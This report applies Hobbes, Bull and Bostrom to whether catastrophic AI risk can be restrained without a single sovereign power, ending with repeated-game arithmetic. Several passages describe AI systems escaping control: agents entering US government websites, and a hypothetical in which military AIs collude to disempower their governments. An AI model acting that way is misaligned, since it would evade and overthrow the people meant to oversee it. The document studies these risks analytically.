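# Order without a sovereign: whether dangerous AI can be restrained without a single controlling power

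## Hobbes's argument and its use for AI

Order without a sovereign exists when people, groups or countries keep the peace among themselves without a ruler over all of them. Political philosophers have disagreed since at least the seventeenth century about whether it is possible and how much strain it can bear. In recent years, writers have extended this disagreement to AI. Some hold that AI able to cause a catastrophe will be safe only if one power controls it. Others reply that humanity has often restrained dangerous actors without any such power, and could do so again.

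Political theorists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a common government over some set of actors, not disorder. France and Japan live in anarchy with respect to each other, since no government rules both, and nobody expects them to fight. Order is a pattern of conduct that secures basic goals such as safety from violence and the keeping of agreements. A sovereign is a power that can compel everyone within its domain and that no one else can compel. Under these definitions, whether order can exist in anarchy depends on how people and institutions behave, whereas the everyday sense of "anarchy" as chaos rules it out by definition.

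### The war of every man against every man

The most famous argument that order requires a sovereign comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes had lived through the English Civil War and thought almost any government was better than a return to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*. Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* concerns people who live "without a common power to keep them all in awe", a condition later readers call the state of nature.

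Hobbes's argument starts from the premise that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger, so strength alone keeps nobody safe and everyone can hope to get what they want. When two people want a thing they cannot share, they become enemies. Each knows this about the other, and the resulting distrust does more harm than the quarrel itself. Someone who plants a good field must expect others to band together and take it, and whoever takes it faces the same threat from the next band. The reasonable response is what Hobbes calls anticipation, which means mastering as many people as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger. Even those who would be content with modest bounds have to do this, because some people enjoy conquest and will become more powerful than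 anyone who only defends.

Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, "diffidence" (his word for distrust) makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack over reputation. Distrust is the most troubling because it can lead two people to war even when neither wishes the other harm.

Hobbes also defines war unusually, as any stretch of time in which people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Under such conditions nobody farms, builds, trades or studies, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". This definition makes him hard to refute by pointing to years without fighting, because a critic has to show that people had some assurance of peace in those years and did not just happen to avoid a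 battle.

Hobbes did not believe this war had ever existed across the whole world. He pointed to civil wars, to parts of America as he wrongly imagined them, and to people who lock their chests even where there are laws and officers to punish theft. He also pointed to kings, who watch one another like gladiators, though he acknowledged that their rivalry does not cause their subjects the same misery.

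In chapter 17 of Leviathan, Hobbes argues that only a sovereign can end the war. People can see by reason that they should seek peace and be just and merciful, but they act on this only when it is safe, and "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He considers the alternatives one at a time. A small alliance fails because a few extra fighters on the other side can defeat it. A large crowd in which each member follows private judgement fails because its members quarrel about how to use their strength. An army united for one war falls apart when the common enemy is gone. Bees and ants live together without a ruler because their private good coincides with the common good, but people compare themselves with their neighbours, think themselves fitter to govern, and can use speech to make evil look like good. Hobbes concludes that everyone must agree with everyone else to hand the right of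 governing themselves to one person or assembly, and to treat that sovereign's acts as their own. He also counts as sovereign a conqueror who spares the defeated in return for obedience.

This sovereign must also be undivided and unlimited. If one body makes law and another enforces it, the two may disagree, causing paralysis or war. If the sovereign's authority has limits, somebody must decide when it has overstepped them. If a judge decides, the judge's authority is either unlimited, which makes the judge the real sovereign, or limited, which requires another judge, and so on without end. Anyone who proposes several centres of power instead of one needs to answer this regress argument.

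Hobbes held that the duty to obey ends when the sovereign no longer protects, and that subjects may resist when their lives are in danger. But if each subject judges whether the protection is good enough, then private judgement, which caused the trouble to begin with, survives under the sovereign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some commentators regard this as the theory's fatal weakness. Commentators also disagree about what drives the violence where there is no sovereign. People may be short-sighted. They may be rational but caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Or a proud and violent few may force everyone else to arm. The remedy depends on the cause, since a change in incentives might free rational people from a prisoner's dilemma but would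 do little about someone who enjoys conquest for its own sake.

### The argument applied to AI

In this report, dangerous AI means AI that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or through its own actions. The Leviathan argument for AI is as follows.

1. Actors with no common power over them cannot reliably restrain one another.
2. Advanced AI puts catastrophic harm within the reach of such actors.
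3. Unreliable restraint of catastrophic harm is intolerable.
4. So one power must control dangerous AI.

The usual modern illustration of Hobbes's claim about restraint is the race between states. Military and political leaders are speeding up the deployment of advanced AI systems because they believe their adversaries will otherwise get there first, which *Against Coercion* (2026) describes as a "classic Hobbesian trap". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts a similar point from critics of a proposed moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), who say that all states might be better off if all stopped, yet each gains by carrying on while the others stop. The paper argues in reply that this depends on how much harm a state expects to suffer if it loses control of what it builds. If each state expects enough harm, stopping is in its own interest, so the trap depends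 partly on states' beliefs, which can change.

On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI firms signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Few modern agreements come closer to Hobbes's covenant without a sword. The firms may still keep it, since a company can have reasons to keep its word other than a legal penalty.

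How reliable restraint needs to be depends on the harm. The police fail to stop some burglaries, and nobody calls for world government to prevent them. But a safeguard with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in fifty years, and few would accept those odds if one failure would kill hundreds of millions of people. Examples of restraint that mostly worked are therefore not enough to answer the Leviathan argument.

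More people hold some part of the conclusion than hold all of it. Proponents of one version, which circulates in online debate about AI risk, argue that training a system of given ability gets cheaper as methods improve, so more people can afford one every year. They add that deterrence works among a few powers with much to lose but breaks down as the number of armed actors grows. They conclude that the leading states should close off the most dangerous abilities early, while they still can, and keep enforcing the restriction. They usually concede that the resulting concentration of power is also a danger, but judge it the smaller one.

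In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the AI policy writer Samuel Hammond treats Hobbes's case as one about negative externalities, the harms that one person's conduct imposes on others. The more a technology empowers individuals, the more harm they can do to one another, and where that harm is high he expects "either civil conflict or a draconian enforcement regime". But he wants liberal democracies to find a third way between "degenerate anarchy and an AI Leviathan", and in the first part of the work he explicitly declines to argue for a pause in development.

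Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Here the Leviathan is a national government and its subjects are firms. If the United States nationalized its AI companies, it would still face China with no common power above them both. *Lev-AI-athan*, an unsigned essay, discusses the idea that a single well-controlled AI system might do the enforcing instead. So "one power" can mean a government over its own companies, one state over other states, a world authority, or an AI system, and the reasons for one of these may not support the others.

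Adam Thierer, an opponent of the Leviathan argument, complains in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings the claim that "powerful technology must be centrally managed". That record is a fair reason for suspicion. But the Leviathan argument depends on whether AI puts more destruction within reach than earlier technologies did, and the record does not settle that.

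### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful treatment of that point in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

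Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have seen that he must keep the discovery secret, but he could not have done so. Explaining the danger to colleagues would have spread the knowledge, and if he had kept quiet, they would have found it for themselves. A ban on nuclear physics would have led the expelled students to guess at the reason, and glass, metal and batteries are too common to restrict. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments turn to informants, police raids and execution on the spot after several cities have burned. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse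 altogether. The real world avoided this because the materials for a bomb happen to be hard to make, which nobody chose.

The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone abhors. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states, especially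 where vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. These few are undeterrable actors, meaning that no threat of punishment will stop them.

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what causes the harm. His Type-1, "easy nukes", covers technologies that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. The easier such a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. If a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear device, civilisation might well survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in that time that could kill billions from a single release, it probably would not. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which is more than eight thousand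 people in a world of eight billion. Making people kinder would not help much either. Halving the number of such actors might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how few of them a new technology would require.

"Safe first strike" (Type-2a) involves powerful actors with ordinary motives. Each nuclear superpower eventually had weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, so neither could gain by striking first. If a new technology made submarines easy to find, fear alone might start a war that neither side wanted, through the kind of distrust Hobbes described. In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), no single actor can do great harm, but billions of people each do a little because they profit from it, and the combined harm is ruinous. Bostrom guesses that a gain of less than 1 per cent of yearly income might be enough to tempt half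 the world.

The last category (Type-0) is accident. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet, although everyone involved had agreed that it was worth doing. Bostrom distinguishes this from a similar case that he counts as a failure of coordination. If the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that testing an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question, they would have wanted to wait. But they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Of all Bostrom's cases, this one most resembles rival developers racing to build AI that each suspects might escape its control.

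He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though steering away from particular dangers makes sense. Changing people's motives on the necessary scale looks infeasible. The other two ways are to strengthen policing within states and governance between them, both of which are inadequate in the default condition. For policing, he imagines a "freedom tag", worn round the neck, with cameras and microphones whose output AI checks in real time. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Stronger governance would require institutions that hold states to cooperation even when they have strong reasons to defect. Some dangers call for both, because a state able to police its citizens may choose not to.

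The warning before a disaster might last only days or hours, so Bostrom thinks the machinery to prevent it would have to exist beforehand. But *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as when the League of Nations came out of the First World War and the United Nations out of the Second. If both are right, the institutions needed to prevent a catastrophe tend to be built only after one. The paper also identifies the lack of red lines, especially for AI that humans could not contain, as the main deficit in AI governance today.

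Bostrom is not a plain advocate of world government. He calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He deliberately says almost nothing about the costs of the remedy, beyond noting that surveillance could entrench despots and that a captured world government might permanently end political progress, and he offers no overall verdict. The hypothesis does not mention a sovereign. It requires that civilisation leave the default condition, which several institutions working together might conceivably manage. He says that one dominant superpower would be enough in theory, but not that it is the only option. The power he has in mind is also narrower than Hobbes's, since it must prevent devastation but may leave other matters alone. The hypothesis therefore gives some support to the claims that AI may put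 catastrophe within reach and that unreliable restraint would then be intolerable. The claim that restraint without a common power must be unreliable needs a separate argument.

### Three routes to catastrophe

AI could cause a catastrophe in more than one way, and an arrangement that prevents one may do nothing about another. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) lists misuse (such as help with a novel biological weapon), loss of control over powerful goal-directed systems, and upsets to the international balance of power that trigger military escalation. This report uses those three routes, widened slightly to include races between companies.

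**Misuse by individuals or small groups.** This is the "easy nukes" case with software in place of glass and metal. The threat of punishment may not deter those responsible, so restraint has to work by keeping the means away from them or catching them in time.

States and firms that might fight or race one another are few and visible, and they have a lot to lose, so threats and promises can influence them. But each has reason to strike first or skimp on safety. Another danger is that one of them could pull far ahead. Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top few AI companies were within months of one another, and warns that a leading firm could gain unprecedented power. A decisive advantage, meaning a lead so great that the others can no longer punish the leader, would end the rough equality from which Hobbes began.

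**Loss of control over AI systems themselves.** This kind of harm can happen without anyone intending it, and the AI system that causes it is not party to any agreement. Görgen recounts that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. That was far from a catastrophe, but it was the same kind of failure. Cotra describes a much worse case, in which the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries each pursue aims their makers never intended and cooperate to disempower both governments. Bostrom's categories fit this route awkwardly. It counts as an accident if everyone agreed to take the risk and as a coordination failure if rivals rushed one another into it, but neither category allows for a technology that acts on its own.

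A single controlling power would help more with misuse and races than with loss of control. It could police misuse, and it could end a race because it would have no rivals. But it could also lose control of its own AI system, and then no rival would be in a position to notice or stop it.

### What a rebuttal might claim

People who reject the Leviathan argument may be defending any of three claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

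The existence claim is that some groups or states have kept the peace and honoured agreements with no ruler above them. History can establish this, which is enough to refute the view that anarchy always means war. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) appeal to this kind of history in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The summary of their article lists nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that "we have governed" before. This happened without a world government, so the precedents are real, but whether they carry over to AI depends on how much AI resembles nuclear weapons or infectious diseases.

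The sufficiency claim is that order without a sovereign would be enough to restrain dangerous AI. It is much harder to defend, because it has to hold for misuse, racing and loss of control, and as reliably as preventing a catastrophe requires. A treaty that two careful governments have kept for decades is good evidence that racing can be restrained, but almost no evidence that a lone attacker can be.

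The preferability claim is that order without a sovereign would be better than a sovereign, all things considered. Assessing it means counting the costs that Bostrom set aside. *The Shattered Leviathan* takes from Bullock, Hammond and Krier a distinction between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that AI has equipped for total surveillance and control, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its authority to private actors with their own AI. A sovereign strong enough to prevent the second risks becoming the first. A centralised project run without enough caution or security could also do more damage to national security than the present arrangement, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*.

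The preferability claim does not depend on the sufficiency claim. Someone might think that overlapping rules and mutual threats would leave a serious risk of catastrophe, and still prefer them because the risk under a single power would be larger. Another person might prefer a sovereign even if they thought the rules and threats would prevent a catastrophe, because a sovereign would end wars and might relieve poverty.

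## The domestic analogy between persons and states

Hobbes argued from what individual people would do to one another, while the Leviathan argument for AI is mostly about states and companies. Extending his argument to states requires the claim that states without a common power behave as people without one would. Scholars of international relations call this step the domestic analogy, where "domestic" means inside a state. Hedley Bull, who did most to make the term familiar, defined it in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) as the argument that states, like individuals, "are capable of orderly social life only if" they "stand in awe of a common power".

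The domestic analogy combines two claims. The first is that states with no government above them are in a state of nature, and so in Hobbes's condition of war. The second is that they can leave that condition only by submitting to a common power, as individuals do. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, as Hobbes seems to have done.

### Hobbes on relations between sovereigns

In a passage from *De Cive* quoted in David Singh Grewal's *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), Hobbes calls relations between commonwealths "a state of hostility". He says that a pause in the fighting is only an intermission, during which each side judges its safety by its enemy's strength and plans, not by agreements. The historian Richard Tuck, whom Grewal cites, suggests that early modern philosophers may first have drawn the analogy from states to persons, using the princes they saw living without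 a ruler to imagine how individuals must once have lived.

Yet Hobbes never proposed a sovereign over sovereigns. Grewal points out that he can hardly have overlooked the idea, since Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed dominion over the whole earth. Hobbes gives his reason in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, just after he compares kings to gladiators. Because sovereigns "uphold thereby, the industry of their subjects", their hostility does not bring the misery that comes with the liberty of individuals. A farmer with no government has little time to work his field because he must guard it, but a king's soldiers at the frontier let thousands of farmers plough. Critics of the system of states have sometimes left this reason out. Suganami (1985) reports in *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945* that one of them, Frederick Schuman, quoted the passage about kings but replaced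 the sentence about industry with an ellipsis.

Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, gives another reason why Hobbes's premises might not lead to a contract for world government. People form states partly to defend themselves against outsiders, and mankind as a whole has no outsiders. But Bull also notes that Hobbes's theory offers no good reason to resist a world government set up by conquest. If "some new Alexander" were close to ruling everyone, and other governments could no longer protect their people, a Hobbesian individual would seem bound to submit. This is a problem for anyone who cites Hobbes in favour of a single power over AI, because his premises only weakly support a treaty among governments. They give much better support to obeying whichever state or company gained a decisive advantage and then offered protection.

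Grewal thinks Hobbes stopped at the state for a more hopeful reason, which was that the cure for civil war would also cure war between states. On this reading, much quarrelling comes from fear and the love of glory, which Hobbes analysed as pleasure in having more power than a rival. A well-ordered state makes its citizens equal under one authority, so their desire to dominate fades and the state does not start wars for glory. It also has little reason to start them for profit, which Hobbes likened to gambling, at which few succeed. Because it can fortify its borders and send out spies, it has less need than a lone individual to strike first. A world of well-ordered states would then be largely peaceful without a ruler over it.

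Grewal calls this reconstruction "necessarily speculative", since Hobbes never described such a world. The reconstruction also conflicts with a late dialogue by Hobbes, in which a lawyer says that nations will invade one another "upon every visible advantage" because no common power can punish them. Grewal discounts the remark, arguing that Hobbes wrote the dialogue to undermine the lawyer's views. That may be right, but even on Grewal's reading, peace depends partly on states being easier to defend than people are, so a technology that made states easy to destroy would weaken that peace.

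### Bull's three objections

Bull argues against both the diagnosis and the remedy in chapter 2 of *The Anarchical Society*. He first objects that relations between states do not look much like Hobbes's state of nature, in which there is no industry, trade or learning, there are no notions of right and wrong, and there is war, in the sense of a known readiness to fight. Bull grants that states are at war in this sense, but they also farm and trade, and their governments appeal to legal and moral rules and expect one another to observe many of them.

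Bull also thinks the analogy starts from a mistake about individuals. Fear of the government is only one of the things that keep order inside a country. People also keep the peace because it benefits both sides, because they feel they belong to the same community, and out of habit. Some societies have kept order without a government, and even where there is one, its rulers often obey a constitution that no higher power enforces. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson has explored this similarity between constitutional and international law. If order among individuals has several sources, states that lack a common power lack only one of them. The objection leaves open whether the other sources are strong enough, which is most of the dispute over catastrophic weapons.

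The objection that matters most for AI is that states are unlike people. Bull takes part of it from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who observed that people must sleep every day, often fall ill in body or mind, and are finally overcome by old age. A commonwealth can protect itself against these weaknesses, since its guards take turns and new ones replace the old. One person can also kill another instantly and irreversibly, whereas defeat in war has rarely meant the extinction of the defeated people. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, adds that because states are artificial, people can take them apart and rebuild them after an invasion. Finally, states are less equal in their vulnerability than people are in Hobbes's state of nature, where the weakest person can kill the strongest. A small state has usually had no means of destroying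 a great power.

Bull concludes that anarchy is more tolerable among states than among individuals, and that states can keep order through shared institutions such as diplomacy and the balance of power. But he adds that nuclear weapons raise the possibility that war could be "a single, instantaneous blow", and that if they spread to many small states, the weakest might after all be able to kill the strongest. So some of the differences between states and people depend on what weapons exist. States have so far lived with nuclear weapons without a common ruler, but Bull's caveat leaves open whether they could do the same with another technology.

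### The Hobbesian case for world government

Suganami objects that when Bull calls anarchy among states tolerable, it is "unclear to whom". Bull's point about industry and trade concerns the lives of citizens, but his points about sleep, sudden death and unequal strength concern states, treated as though they were people. A state may survive a war that kills a tenth of its population, so the argument that states are hard to destroy does not show that anarchy is tolerable for their citizens.

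Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, bases the case for world government on Hobbes's concern with individuals. Hobbes values a political body only for what it does for the people under it, so nothing in his principles rules out creating a larger one if it would protect them better. Sætra also answers the objection that the state of nature contains individuals while world politics contains organised groups. Hobbes allowed for alliances in the state of nature and only denied that anyone could rely on them, so the existence of groups does not prove that people have escaped it. On this view, people may still be in the state of nature, grouped into very large confederacies.

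Sætra offers two pieces of evidence from 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine, and NATO members sent money and equipment but would not fight, for fear of a wider war. In the same months, the UN's climate panel reported that deep cuts in emissions were technically and economically possible, yet states were not making them. Sætra mentions AI only in passing, noting that others have made similar arguments about it, and says the weaknesses of the system of states are much older than such technologies.

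Other writers have reached the same conclusion through different arguments. Grewal cites the philosopher Timo Airaksinen, who argued that the reasons that justify a government justify a world government in exactly the same way, and the theorist Alexander Wendt, who considers a world state inevitable. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school, which treats world politics as a struggle for power, came to favour a global state because of nuclear weapons. In February 2026, Cambridge University Press's *The State of Nature* described the international stage as increasingly like Hobbes's state of nature, where only power and the goodwill of the powerful provide security.

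The Ukrainian example is weaker than it looks. A world government trying to stop Russia would have had to fight it or credibly threaten to, with the same risk of escalation, and any fighting would have been a civil war on the scale of a world war. The government would have prevented the invasion only if it had already been so strong that no region dared to defy it. Hobbes describes the benefits of a sovereign with such strength but does not explain how to create one safely. Bull, in Suganami's account, likewise held that a world government could not guarantee peace between hostile communities forced to live under it.

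Some people accept the analogy but say that states could never trust one another enough to found a world government. Grewal quotes the political theorist Michael Williams, who raises a dilemma for them. If states are like Hobbes's individuals, and distrust stops states from making a contract, then it should have stopped the individuals too, and Hobbes's sovereign could never have been created by agreement. The only ways out are to find a relevant difference between people and states, which weakens the analogy, or to say that the sovereign is created by conquest.

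### Which analogy is at work

Rolf argues in *The state of nature analogy in international relations theory* that writers on world politics use the term "domestic analogy" for two nearly opposite analogies. Hobbes compared states to people who have no government. Rolf calls this a state of nature analogy and would keep "domestic analogy" for comparisons with life inside a country that already has a government. The lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht reasoned in this second way. As Suganami recounts, he noted that domestic courts will not uphold a contract signed under duress, while traditional international law upheld treaties that a victor had forced on the defeated, and he wanted international law to adopt the domestic rule. His proposal can appeal to people who do not believe in Hobbes's war of all against all.

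The distinction helps in assessing arguments about AI. Someone who proposes an international body to license powerful models, because national agencies license medicines and aircraft, is reasoning from life under government. The proposal may fail because no one can enforce the licences, but it does not depend on Hobbes's picture of human nature, and it may involve no sovereign. Someone who says that American and Chinese laboratories must race because nobody stands above their governments is reasoning from the state of nature. Evidence against one of these arguments may not weaken the other.

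In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979, revised edition 1999), Beitz attacks the comparison between international relations and the state of nature. He argues that Hobbes's prediction of war would carry over to states only if they were the only actors, had roughly equal power, ran their internal affairs independently of one another, and had no reliable grounds for expecting others to keep rules without a superior to enforce them. Beitz denies that any of these four conditions holds. Alliances and regional organisations have sometimes settled conflicts peacefully, and multinational companies and networks of officials push governments to cooperate where their interests cross borders.

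Beitz's argument is effective against the claim that anarchy must lead to war, but less so against the Leviathan argument, which requires only that restraint be unreliable. He says that no one should expect coalitions to last forever, and asks whether they have lasted long enough to contribute to peace. Some plainly have, but a coalition to contain a technology that could kill hundreds of millions of people would have to last as long as the danger did. Companies with interests in several countries do not always push towards caution either, since an AI developer may lobby its government for speed.

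### Whether AI restores Hobbes's conditions

Bull's caveat about nuclear weapons suggests judging AI by taking each feature that made Hobbes's state of nature unbearable and asking between whom AI would bring it back.

AI at present makes states less equal in their power to kill, because only a few countries have companies able to build the most capable systems. This could produce Bull's new Alexander, a single state that nobody can resist. If such systems later spread through theft, open publication or cheaper training, small states might gain the means to ruin large ones, and the world would look more like the one Bull feared nuclear weapons would produce. Rival companies, by contrast, can bankrupt one another but have no obvious reason to kill one another's employees, who can look for other work if their company fails.

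Hobbes thought the weakest man could already kill the strongest, so AI could not make individuals more equal in this respect. But it could change the relation between an individual and a state. A government keeps order among its citizens because it is far stronger than any of them. If AI helped a handful of people make and release a lethal pathogen, they could do to a state what Hobbes's weakest man could do to the strongest. The domestic analogy compares persons without a sovereign to states without one, so it does not describe this situation, which arises inside a country that has a sovereign. Greater fear of the sovereign would not stop someone who cannot be deterred. The sovereign would have to control materials or watch people closely, which is a different and far more intrusive job than the one Hobbes gave it.

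It is hard to find a way for one state to deal another a sudden and final blow. An AI-assisted attack on power grids might come without warning and cause great suffering, but engineers can repair a grid. A disease spreads over weeks and may reach the country that released it. The closest case is Bostrom's example of exposed submarines, if AI could find them all at once. AI would then be dangerous mainly because it would upset the existing balance between nuclear powers.

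Automated monitoring does not tire, which strengthens Spinoza's point that a state, unlike a man, does not have to sleep. But guards who take turns protect a city because they do not all doze off at once. If a government handed much of its defence to copies of one AI model, the copies would share the same flaws, and an attacker who found one flaw could get past all of them.

AI may also bring back the uncertainty that Hobbes thought drove people to strike first. On Grewal's account, states can live with less fear than individuals partly because they can learn what their neighbours are planning. An army massing at a border is hard to hide. An AI model's abilities are much harder to judge from outside, and even its developers may not know them all. Two governments that could count each other's missiles might have only a vague idea of each other's AI, and so could have reason to assume the worst.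 Of Hobbes's conditions, this uncertainty is the one AI seems most likely to restore between states. Inspectors could remedy it without a world ruler if they can find reliable ways to check what states are building.

Companies in the same country do not fit the analogy well, because they already have a common power. If they race recklessly, their government has failed to use its authority, and the remedy is for it to act. Companies in different countries have no shared government, but each has its own government, which could restrain it. *State of nature versus states as firms* points out that the theorist Kenneth Waltz made the comparison the other way round, modelling states on firms in a market. He wrote that states, "especially big ones, are like major corporations". Firms can face intense competition even when courts and police are working normally, so a race between laboratories is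 not by itself evidence of a state of nature.

Hobbes tolerated anarchy between sovereigns because their subjects could still get on with their work. That still holds in the ordinary sense, since countries competing over AI continue to trade and grow. But Hobbes was measuring the misery of daily life, so his argument overlooks a rivalry that leaves farmers undisturbed for thirty years and then kills most of them. Beitz doubted that Hobbes's claim was accurate even about ordinary war. Hobbes's argument is no longer a good enough reason to leave dangerous AI without a common power.

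An AI system beyond its makers' control would differ from both a person and a state. It would be more like a state in that it would not sleep or grow old, and no single attack would destroy it if it had copied itself widely. But it would have no population whose work and safety depended on peace, and that dependence is a large part of why Hobbes expected sovereigns to be less dangerous to one another than individuals are.

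### The same problem for the other side

Many critics of Hobbes rely on evidence about small groups, such as fishers who agree on catch limits for a shared coastal ground and ranchers who settle disputes over stray cattle without going to court. Concluding from these cases that states can restrain one another over AI is an argument by analogy. In the general form Suganami sets out, something is true of one case, a second case is like it, so it must be true of the second case too. Anyone who argues this way from fishers to states is comparing states to people, just as Hobbes did.

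Bull's objection that states are unlike individuals therefore applies here too, though some of the differences help the critics' case. Fishers meet daily and can see each other's boats, while a government may know little about a laboratory on another continent. But states last much longer than people, cannot move away from their neighbours, and are few enough to keep track of one another, all of which should help them keep agreements. Individuals who use AI for mass murder have none of these features, so a fishing village is a poor guide to stopping them.

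Even without any analogy, the cases of the fishers and ranchers support the claim that some groups keep order with no ruler above them. To support conclusions about states, companies or lone attackers, someone must first show that these actors resemble the fishers and ranchers in the respects that matter.

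## Agreements that hold without an enforcer

People keep many agreements that nobody could force them to keep. A shopkeeper who cheats a regular supplier saves some money once and then has to find another supplier. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Most order without a sovereign rests on agreements of this kind. Hobbes gave an early explanation of why someone might keep covenants without the sword, though he thought they were only words.

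### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Hobbes gives the explanation in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where he answers a character he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one may count as unjust. He asks whether a person might still reasonably break one when doing so benefits him, especially when the gain is so great that he need no longer fear "the power of other men". The standard example is seizing a kingdom.

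Hobbes first replies that an act likely to destroy the person who does it is unwise, even if it happens to benefit him. He then points out that in a condition of war nobody can survive on his own strength, so everyone needs allies. A man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in an alliance only if they misjudge him. He cannot count on that, and he will die if they cast him out. Hobbes adds that a usurper cannot reasonably expect his rebellion to succeed, and that a successful rebellion teaches others to try the same thing.

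*The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR*, published by E-International Relations, treats this passage as a theory of cooperation under anarchy, in which the cheat suffers because no other group will take him in. It even concludes that cooperating becomes the best choice whatever the others do. That goes too far, because Hobbes limits his reply to cases where one party has already performed or some power can compel performance, and says that mutual promises without any security "are no covenants". His argument gives someone who has received help a reason to return it, but gives nobody a reason to go first. The penalty is also severe only if other groups hear what the cheat did, and only because an outcast dies, whereas a government that leaves a treaty in disgrace usually survives.

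Hobbes's answer to the usurper matters most for AI. He claims that nobody can count on gaining a position beyond everyone else's reach, not that it would be unreasonable to take one. If a state or company could count on AI to give it that position, this part of his reply would fail.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theory makes Hobbes's reasoning more exact. In a prisoner's dilemma, where two parties choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, there are four possible payoffs:

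- T, the temptation, goes to a party that defects while the other cooperates.
- R, the reward, goes to each party when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each party when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a party that cooperates while the other defects.

The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, which is why each party does better by defecting if they meet only once.

Now suppose the two parties meet repeatedly with no fixed end. The discount factor, δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is low for parties who are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round. Suppose too that both use permanent retaliation, meaning that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever.

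A party that always cooperates receives R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A party that defects receives T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation therefore pays when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The top of the fraction is the cheat's immediate gain over cooperating, and the bottom is how far the cheat's payoff falls once retaliation begins. With T=5, R=3 and P=1, the values in *Repeated Games*, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Two parties who value the next round at least half as much as the present one can therefore keep an agreement without an enforcer.

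Permanent retaliation is a harsh response to what might be one bad decision, and milder punishments can work if the parties are more patient. The calculations in *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* imply that, for these payoffs, two rounds of punishment followed by forgiveness are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and three rounds are enough if it is at least about 0.54.

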